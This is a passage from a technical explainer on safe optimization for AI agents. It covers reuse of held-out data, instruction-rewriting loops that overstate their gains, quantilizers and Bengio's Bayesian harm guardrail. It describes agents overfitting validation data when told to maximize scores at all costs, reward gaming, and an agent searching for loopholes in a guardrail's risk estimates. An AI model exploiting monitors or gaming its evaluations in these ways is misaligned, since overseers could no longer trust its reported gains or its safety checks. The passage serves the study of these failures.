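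The drawback is that strict selection leaves few calibration cases to use. If the agent takes the highest prediction among 100 independent candidates, on average only about 20 of 999 calibration cases would have a higher prediction than the other 99 candidates. That is usually enough for 90% coverage, but 99% coverage needs at least 99 cases.

These methods don't need the agent's action probabilities, but in their basic form they require a pool of candidates exchangeable with the calibration cases. Prinster and colleagues note that this assumption is unnatural for biological design, where the agent generates its own candidates. Jin and Candès have since developed a weighted version for covariate shift, which again requires likelihood ratios.

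### Known probabilities, overlap and stable situations

When an agent generates its own actions, the weighted methods need each action's probability under both the old and new policies. For a language model, the probability of an answer can be computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Gradient ascent on a surrogate has no such formula, so the engineer has to estimate the distribution by running the search many times. Prinster and colleagues warn that the exact guarantee no longer holds if such estimates contain errors.

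The safe data must also overlap with the new policy's choices, because reweighting old trips provides no evidence about a route the dispatcher never used, such as the railway yard. Capping the ratio keeps the robot out of the yard, so it can't discover that the yard is a good route.

Finally, the situations and the outcomes of each action must stay the same. Conformal policy control corrects for changes in the robot's behavior, but not for changes in the city. If a school opens beside the canal, the risk to pedestrians there will be higher than it was in the old trips, and the owner will need new trips to recalibrate the policy.

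## How often can the same calibration or test data be reused?

New trips are slow to collect and some may end in collisions, so the robot's owner may want to test every new policy on the same 2,000 held-out trips. The first test is fair because those trips had no influence on the policy. Adaptive reuse begins when the owner changes the policy in response to the result and tests it again on the same trips. The new version then depends on those trips, and after many rounds the policy may fit their chance features, such as an unusually quiet week on the canal path.

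Picking the best of several candidates and running many tests can both produce false improvements, even with new data in every round. Standard corrections for multiple testing handle these errors, but Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that these corrections assume nobody used the test data to design the candidates. Adaptive reuse of the data breaks that assumption.

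### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on a test set. Suppose a contest has $n = 4{,}000$ test cases whose hidden yes-or-no labels are coin flips, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new cases. A contestant takes these steps:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and note the accuracy of each.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
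3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

The kept lists average only 50.6%, but their small advantages add up. Each one gives the right answer to a case with probability $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, and about $k/2$ of them vote. By the normal approximation, the majority is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with the best single list:

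| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

Only the final submission uses the earlier scores, yet that is enough to make the bias grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50%.

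### Fixed and adaptive questions

Suppose each question asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a policy's collision rate. If someone fixes all $k$ questions before seeing the data, the probability that any sample average is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The number of fixed questions can therefore grow exponentially with the sample size. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, 2,000 cases are enough for about 550 fixed questions, and 10,000 cases are enough for about $10^{20}$. With adaptive questions, the majority vote reaches a 5-point error after only about 100 questions for 2,000 cases, or 500 for 10,000.

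Adding noise to the answers lets the same data be reused more often. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proposed using differential privacy, which requires that changing any one case in the data hardly changes the distribution of answers. The answers then reveal little about particular cases, so an analyst can't fit later questions to those cases. With $n$ cases, a fast algorithm can answer about $n^2$ adaptive questions this way, and a much slower one can answer exponentially many.

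Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no fast algorithm can answer many more than $n^3$ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to order $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), so the fast algorithm is nearly optimal. Both results rest on a standard assumption from cryptography and apply only when the data has enough features. With about $n^2$ features, the $n^2$ limit applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time.

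In Steinke and Ullman's proof, an analyst who knows the true distribution uses the answers to work out which cases are in the sample, then asks a question for which that sample is unrepresentative. Few real analysts or agents behave like this, so these limits describe the worst case.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can consult the held-out data only through these steps:

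1. Set a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise, draw new noise for the threshold, and subtract one from a budget $B$.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

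An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the two averages roughly agree, which reveals very little about the held-out cases. The analyst can therefore ask exponentially many questions in $n$, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than $n^2$. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

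The constants in the proof are so large that answering 1,000 questions with a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence requires about 7 million held-out cases for each unit of budget. The experiment succeeded with much less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### The Ladder

Contest organizers mostly need to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports only that:

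1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than a step $\eta$, publish it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, return the old best again.

An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so few different sequences of answers are possible. Each sequence determines the contestant's next submission without any further look at the test data. One can therefore treat all the submissions that could ever arise as fixed in advance and apply the bound for fixed questions to them. With a suitable step, the error of the published best score after $k$ submissions is at most of order

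$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even when the submissions are fixed in advance. The Ladder avoids the $n^2$ limit because it doesn't have to score every submission accurately.

This guarantee also requires a lot of test data. With 1,000 submissions and steps of 5 points, keeping the best score within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 50,000 test cases, compared with about 530 for 1,000 submissions fixed in advance. A practical version replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between two submissions. It showed only a small bias under a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to it. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

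The Ladder assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel copies of an agent that share their results would presumably cause the same problem.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Agents that improve themselves often reuse much smaller test sets. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set of $n$ items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items that the loop never used.

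They registered their hypotheses before the main study, which ran eight loops in each condition. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). These are the results of greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Model size and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus true accuracy, 256 items |
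|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but had no clear benefit on the other two tasks.

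The errors are large partly because most rewrites make the instruction worse. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by $e$ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$. The rewrite will appear to raise accuracy 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured change will be too favorable by $1.53e$ on average.

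Reuse can also reduce overstatement, because an instruction that got a lucky score keeps that score, and later rewrites have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could explain why later changes were less overstated than their model for fresh data predicted (by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items). In a small exploratory test on TREC, drawing 64 new items every generation led to a final gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for reuse. With new items, the loop accepted twice as many changes, and more of them were harmful. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per condition, but it suggests that new data alone won't help much if the agent still accepts every apparent improvement.

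Hu and Tang found similar overstatements in two tools for optimizing instructions. GEPA revises instructions by analyzing failures, and MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of candidates. With 16 validation items, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. MIPROv2's reported gain on Banking77 was 6.6 points too high, and the instructions it returned were on average 1.6 points worse than the original.

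*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a related failure in an agent that updated its memory and its rules for choosing evidence. The agent used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to decide whether to accept them. Its measured gain reached 24 points, but its gain on 100 test questions diverged from that.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

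Hu and Tang tested three rules that demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, using 16 items, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. A Bayesian rule, with a prior from earlier pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average ($p = 0.06$). Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below, which could easily be chance. A standard significance test accepted almost nothing and lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain on TREC. The Bayesian rule improved single decisions on fresh data by 0.77 points each, but this advantage disappeared when the loop reused its items.

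Sun and colleagues had more success with larger test sets. Their method, REUSE, lets the agent see only which candidate won a place in the system, if any, and never a score. Suppose $K$ candidates compete in each round and $p$ have won before round $t$. There are then $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories, and REUSE divides its permitted error $\alpha$ among all of them. Each comparison gets

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

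With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is then a real improvement. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $K = 8$, the allowance is 0.16% in the first round but about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three acceptances. REUSE therefore accepts large early improvements but requires extremely strong evidence for later ones.

In the experiment, a language model modified a program that classifies forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused 2,000 test cases. These are the results of 30 runs per method:

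| Rule | True gain (points) | Overstatement (points) | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best apparent improvement | 7.04 | 0.43 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Equal error allowance for every test | 2.35 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0 |

The simplest rule overstated its total gain by less than half a point, yet 19% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. A final score can therefore be nearly accurate even when many of the decisions behind it were bad. The equal allowance also avoided false improvements, although it doesn't correct for adaptive reuse, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra protection in REUSE is necessary in practice. REUSE's main advantage here was using its error allowance early, when large improvements were still available.

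### Why public benchmarks held up

Machine learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, which could have made much of their reported progress false. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, checked this by collecting new images for a popular benchmark of small photographs. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but newer models lost less than older ones. Adaptive overfitting should have made newer models lose more, because they benefited from more rounds of reuse.

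*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the test to a larger benchmark. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the old and new test sets, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The paper attributes the lower scores on the new set to slightly harder images. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) summarizes a large 2019 study by Roelofs and others of Kaggle contests, which also found little overfitting from reuse. In the 2025 paper's own analysis of automatic tuning, about 60% of runs showed no sign that tuning had favored a worse model.

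Test-set size explains much of the contrast with self-improvement loops. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is 12.5 percentage points with 16 items, 3.1 with 256 and 0.5 with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Researchers' habits probably contribute to the contrast too. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that competing models often make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than submissions, and that researchers tend to publish only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt observe that someone who uses a test set only to check for clear improvements is in effect running the Ladder.

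Later evidence supports a related explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents develop models on eight datasets with repeated access to validation scores. Another agent then summarized each method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent given the training data and a 32-token summary largely reproduced the original performance. A summary that short has little room for accidental details of the validation set.

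The bound is loose. It allows an error of 20 points for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation cases, so the successful reproductions are better evidence than the theorem. Bertran and colleagues also limited agents to one bit of feedback per model, which told them only whether it beat the best so far. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents could not reproduce these false gains from short summaries. The reassuring record of public benchmarks therefore depends on how people and agents search, and may not hold for an optimizer that exploits every available score.

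### The cost of fresh calibration data

Reusing calibration data raises the same problem. If the owner uses the same 2,000 trips to set the cap for one policy after another, the later policies depend on those trips. Without a correction for this feedback, the conformal guarantee no longer holds for the later caps.

Suppose the owner wants to test 20 policies, each designed after the previous result, and wants every estimated average loss within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the trips need no weighting, the bounds above give these requirements:

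| Method | Held-out trips needed in total |
|---|---|
| Fix all 20 policies before testing | 1,337 |
| Reuse the trips but report only pass or fail | 3,511 |
| Use separate trips for every policy | 26,740 |
| Add noise with Thresholdout, with a budget of one | About 4.5 million |

Reporting only pass or fail limits the number of test trips needed, because 20 such results can lead to only about a million possible policies and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. The designer must learn nothing else from those trips, including which ones ended in a collision. If the owner reweights old trips with likelihood ratios of up to 3.3, this kind of bound can require about 11 times as many trips.

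Separate trips can come from splitting existing data or from collecting more. Splitting requires no new data but makes each test less precise. Dividing 2,000 trips into 20 parts, for example, would raise the guaranteed error to 18 points. Collecting new trips takes time and money, but they also reflect changes in the city. Thresholdout needs less data than separate test sets only when there are far more questions. For a million questions, it needs about 11 million cases per unit of budget, while separate data for each question would require 3.5 billion.

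A compromise that needs fewer items is to reuse one set during the search and save a small fresh set for the final estimate. Hu and Tang audited the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items used for its search. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. If the owner uses the audit's result to revise the policy, the next audit needs new items.

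Rare harms need larger audits. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's collision risk is below 2%, the owner needs 149 independent trips without a collision. Showing this for 20 policies with the same overall confidence takes 297 collision-free trips for each policy, or 5,940 in total. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% would pass the 297-trip test only 23% of the time, so a practical test would have to be longer and allow a few collisions.

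## Do pessimism, limited optimization or cautious harm bounds protect the choice?

An audit with fresh trips measures a policy after someone has chosen it. The owner can also build caution into the selection rule through pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious bound on value or harm instead of by the best estimate.

### Bounds that hold for all actions at once

Suppose the robot's owner has a lower bound $L(a)$ on the value of each action, and that with probability $1-\delta$ the bounds hold for every candidate at once. The agent takes the action $\hat a$ with the highest bound. If $b$ is the truly best action, then

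$$v(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(b).$$

The chosen action is at least as good as its lower bound, so the optimizer's curse does no harm here. Choosing it instead of the best action $b$ loses at most $v(b) - L(b)$, which depends only on how precisely the data determine the value of $b$. If an agent instead chooses the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate, and the estimates can be wrong by up to $w(a)$, its loss can reach $w(b) + w(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ may be the action with the least data.

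For the four routes in the shrinkage example, lower bounds that all hold at once with 95% probability lie 2.24 standard deviations below the estimates. The bound is €3.52 for the shopping street and €4.88 for the canal path, so the robot takes the canal path, as it did after shrinkage.

A lower bound that is reliable for each action separately can be unreliable for the action with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 routes all earn €5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of €1. A bound €1.64 below the estimate holds for any given route with 95% probability. But the highest estimate averages €7.51, so the highest bound averages about €5.86. That bound exceeds the true value 99.4% of the time. By the union bound, lowering each estimate by €3.29 instead gives at least a 95% probability that all 100 bounds hold.

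A policy with continuous settings has infinitely many alternatives. To handle this, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) first bounds the loss of one policy fixed in advance. It then covers the whole family with a grid of at most $(8B/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $B$ limits the size of the parameters and $\varepsilon$ sets the spacing, and requires the bound to hold at every grid point. With $B/\varepsilon = 100$, the logarithm of the grid's size is about 67 for ten dimensions and 6.7 million for a million. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound with a margin of 5 percentage points would then need about 14,000 cases for ten dimensions and 1.3 billion for a million, even without accounting for policies between grid points.

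Upper bounds on harm work the same way, as in the method of Guo, Prinster and colleagues for choosing among policies.

### Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data alone, so the agent can't try an action to find out whether its estimate is right. Useful uniform bounds are rarely available for large neural networks, so a common substitute is to train several value models and choose the action with the highest mean minus $k$ standard deviations, much as the cautious cost critics described earlier do for cost.

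An agent that plans with a learned world model can instead subtract a penalty $u(s,a)$ from the reward at every predicted step. Let $V^\pi$ be the true value function of policy $\pi$, $P$ the true distribution of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's. If the rewards are known, the model overestimates the policy's value by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\,V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\,V^\pi(s')\Big)\Big],$$

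where the outer average follows the states and actions that the model predicts. If $u(s,a)$ is at least $\gamma$ times the inner difference for every state, action and policy, the penalized value is a lower bound for all policies at once. The planner can then search as hard as it likes.

An ensemble's disagreement doesn't guarantee this, but it can still help. In the invented superconductor example, the true score was $x - 10z^2$ and the surrogate gave $z$ a false slope of 0.5. Retraining the surrogate on random resamples of the 40 materials would typically give slopes for $z$ with a standard deviation of about 0.5. At the material where the unpenalized search ended, the resampled surrogates' predictions would differ by only about 1.25 points, while the real error was 64, so the penalized score is far from a valid bound there.

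A penalty of two standard deviations nevertheless keeps the search near $z = 0.2$, because moving along $z$ raises the penalty for disagreement more than it raises the predicted score. There it finds a material with a true score of about 6.5. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, the search leaves that region and ends at a true score of about −12.

If a flaw in the data gives every resampled surrogate nearly the same false slope, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty of two standard deviations no longer outweighs the predicted gain, and the search ends at about −30. Ridge regression caused this kind of agreement in the refugee example. The right $k$ is also as hard to find offline as the penalty strength in Conservative Objective Models.

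### Quantilizers

Another approach limits the search, so that its safety doesn't depend on an uncertainty estimate. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If the base policy imitates people, the quantilizer is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

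Let $p(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability $p(a)/q$ and never takes the others. For actions tied at the cutoff, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability in proportion to $p(a)$, so no action ever gets more than $p(a)/q$. Since harm is never negative, the earlier bound for capped likelihood ratios gives

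$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_p[h].$$

With $q = 1\%$, expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a collision on one trip in 10,000, the quantilizer does so on at most one in 100. To quantilize, the robot can draw 1,000 routes from the base policy, rank them and take one of the top ten at random. The bound still holds, because each of the 1,000 draws has at most a one-in-ten chance of being taken.

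The proof doesn't require a harm predictor or knowledge of which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. But the harm can be as large as the bound allows. In the earlier example, where 1% of actions were harmful and scored highest on the agent's goal, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ takes a harmful action 10% of the time, and one with $q = 1\%$ always takes one.

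Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher average predicted value. Any single action might cause all the harm, so a guarantee against every possible pattern of harm requires $\pi(a) \le p(a)/q$ for each action. Under that cap, a policy maximizes average predicted value by giving each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1.

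Penalizing a maximizer for unusual actions doesn't give this guarantee. As Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization*, such an agent still tends to settle on one action, and that action may carry all the hidden loss.

The same proof limits the optimizer's curse. Count only overestimates, $\max(0, \hat v - v)$, and let their average over the base policy's actions be $k$. The quantilizer's average overestimate is then at most $k/q$, so its true value averages at least

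$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat v] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Here are the results if predicted earnings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €1, $k$ is €0.02, and the base policy's collision risk is 0.01%. Earnings are relative to the base policy's average prediction:

| $q$ | Upper bound on collision risk | Average predicted earnings | Guaranteed average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | €0 | −€0.02 |
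| 50% | 0.02% | €0.80 | €0.76 |
| 10% | 0.1% | €1.75 | €1.55 |
| 5% | 0.2% | €2.06 | €1.66 |
| 1% | 1% | €2.67 | €0.67 |
| 0.1% | 10% | €3.37 | −€16.63 |

Lowering $q$ from 1% to 0.1% adds €0.70 to the prediction but makes the risk bound ten times as large. The guaranteed earnings are highest near $q = 5\%$. We can estimate $k$ from held-out trips because it is an average over the base distribution, but 2,000 trips could miss a rare, enormous overestimate.

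### When a quantilizer is not enough

The guarantee is useful only if the base policy's risk is low enough. The dispatcher had 60 collisions in 2,000 held-out trips, a rate of 3%. With a 2% limit, even exact imitation is too dangerous, and at $q = 1\%$ the bound is 300%, which is uninformative. To guarantee 2% at $q = 1\%$, the base policy's risk must be at most 0.02%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 trips without a collision. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

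A quantilizer's harm bound can also be too weak when a rare harm is severe enough. If a base policy causes a catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ may cause one as often as once in 10,000. At 1,000 actions a day, that would be one every ten days on average.

Sequences of choices weaken the guarantee further, and MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly. If the robot quantilizes each of ten decisions separately at $q = 10\%$, a particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy, so a harm that requires ten unusual steps in a row can stop being rare. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

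Carey adds that the argument treats an action's hidden effects only as losses. If the base policy's ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose them by choosing those actions less often. With no limit on hidden gains or losses, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers doubt that optimizing less strongly will be worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the predictor is accurate. They are more positive about training agents over short time horizons, and cite experiments in which this, combined with overseer feedback, prevented language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps. Conformal policy control, which also caps likelihood ratios, loses less performance by using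 calibration data to choose the cap.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Although a quantilizer can work without a harm predictor, the guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a cautious one. The agent keeps a list of theories about the world, each of which assigns a probability of harm to every action. It uses Bayes' rule to weight each theory in proportion to its prior weight times the probability the theory assigned to the observed data.

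The usual prediction is the weighted average over theories, in which a majority can outvote the one theory that correctly predicts harm. The guardrail instead rejects an action if a cautious but still plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories about the canal path:

| Theory | Weight | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 3% |
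| C | 5% | 20% |

The average risk is 2.45%. For independent data, the guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. That is theory C, so the guardrail treats the risk as 20%.

The proposition for this case assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a nonzero prior weight. With probability 1, after some point the true harm never exceeds the cautious theory's prediction. This is because the true theory eventually has the largest weight. The cautious theory's product of weight and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so it must predict at least as much harm. The proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes.

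An agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and those above it. It then uses the highest harm predicted by any theory it kept. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps only A and gives a risk of 1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it also keeps B and gives 3%, and with $\alpha = 0.04$ it keeps all three and gives 20%.

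If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this bound holds for every action at every time. The proof looks at the inverse of the true theory's weight,

$$W_t = \sum_j \frac{P(j)\,P_j(Z_{1:t})}{P(i^*)\,P_{i^*}(Z_{1:t})},$$

where $i^*$ is the true theory, $P(j)$ is the prior weight of theory $j$, and $P_j(Z_{1:t})$ is the probability it gives to the data so far. When the true theory generates the data, $W_t$ never rises on average. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a probability of $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The true theory's weight therefore stays above $\delta P(i^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the guardrail never discards it.

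This bound is uniform, so it holds for any selection rule, as long as the computer can calculate the weights exactly. It can also be extremely cautious. For example, with 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tested the guardrails in a simulated bandit game with ten actions. Each action has ten features that are 0 or 1, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The agent initially treats all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists as equally likely and learns from noisy rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode. The explosion is the harm, so harm is most likely for the actions with the highest rewards.

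With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, with sometimes fewer and sometimes more deaths. The rule for independent data, which relies on assumptions that don't hold in this game, was about as cautious as the guardrail with a small $\alpha$.

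Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the cutoff was a 10% risk of death per action. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would die in 93% of episodes. The limit on each action must therefore be much stricter than the total risk the owner will tolerate over an episode.

The researchers also compared the bounds with the true risks while an agent chose actions at random. For large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theory guarantees, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm. An owner who chose $\alpha$ by how often the bound held on average would miss these underestimates, and an agent that prefers high rewards would find the underestimated actions.

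The paper lists this danger among its open problems. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the weights, and the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

### LawZero's predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, is developing such a predictor, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that it can be trained without acquiring goals of its own. It is rewarded in training for matching the Bayesian probabilities given a fixed dataset, never for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold.

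They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of harm too much. Their theorem is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \cdot R.$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short because it assumes that a finite $C$ exists, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that $R$ isn't small, but $R$ could still be large even if a search didn't find them.

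The argument that $R$ is small relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users of a chatbot gradually, a predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale.

This calculation changes if an agent optimizes against the estimates. Suppose a predictor without goals wrongly approves 1% of harmful replies, with independent errors. By searching for those errors, the agent can still get a coordinated set of harmful replies approved. If it can try 2,000 versions of each of 10,000 replies, it has a 99.998% chance of finding an approved version of every one.

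Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, since they exclude adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. Their accuracy argument assumes that such queries become rarer among the queries made in deployment, but an agent searching for approved actions can make them common.

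LawZero wants to use the predictor to monitor other AI systems. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its research director Iulian Serban calls the predictor the ideal solution for this. According to the same announcement, the argument doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, which LawZero is now studying. One proposal in the paper is to estimate the error in the predictor's risk estimates and adjust the guardrail's threshold accordingly. That would be another uncertainty penalty, and it would fail if the error estimate were too low for the actions the agent searches over.

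### Can anyone check the conditions?

The Bayesian bound holds only if the true theory is on the list of candidate theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on AI-assisted writing, argues that the bound can't enforce this condition. Checking the condition would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could occur, which is much of what the bound was supposed to provide.

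The objection is sound, but the draft goes too far in saying that nothing holds if the condition fails. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* notes that, for independent data, the weights then concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But that divergence is an average over the observed data, so the closest theory can still be badly wrong about a route that the robot rarely took, and selection tends to pick routes with such errors.

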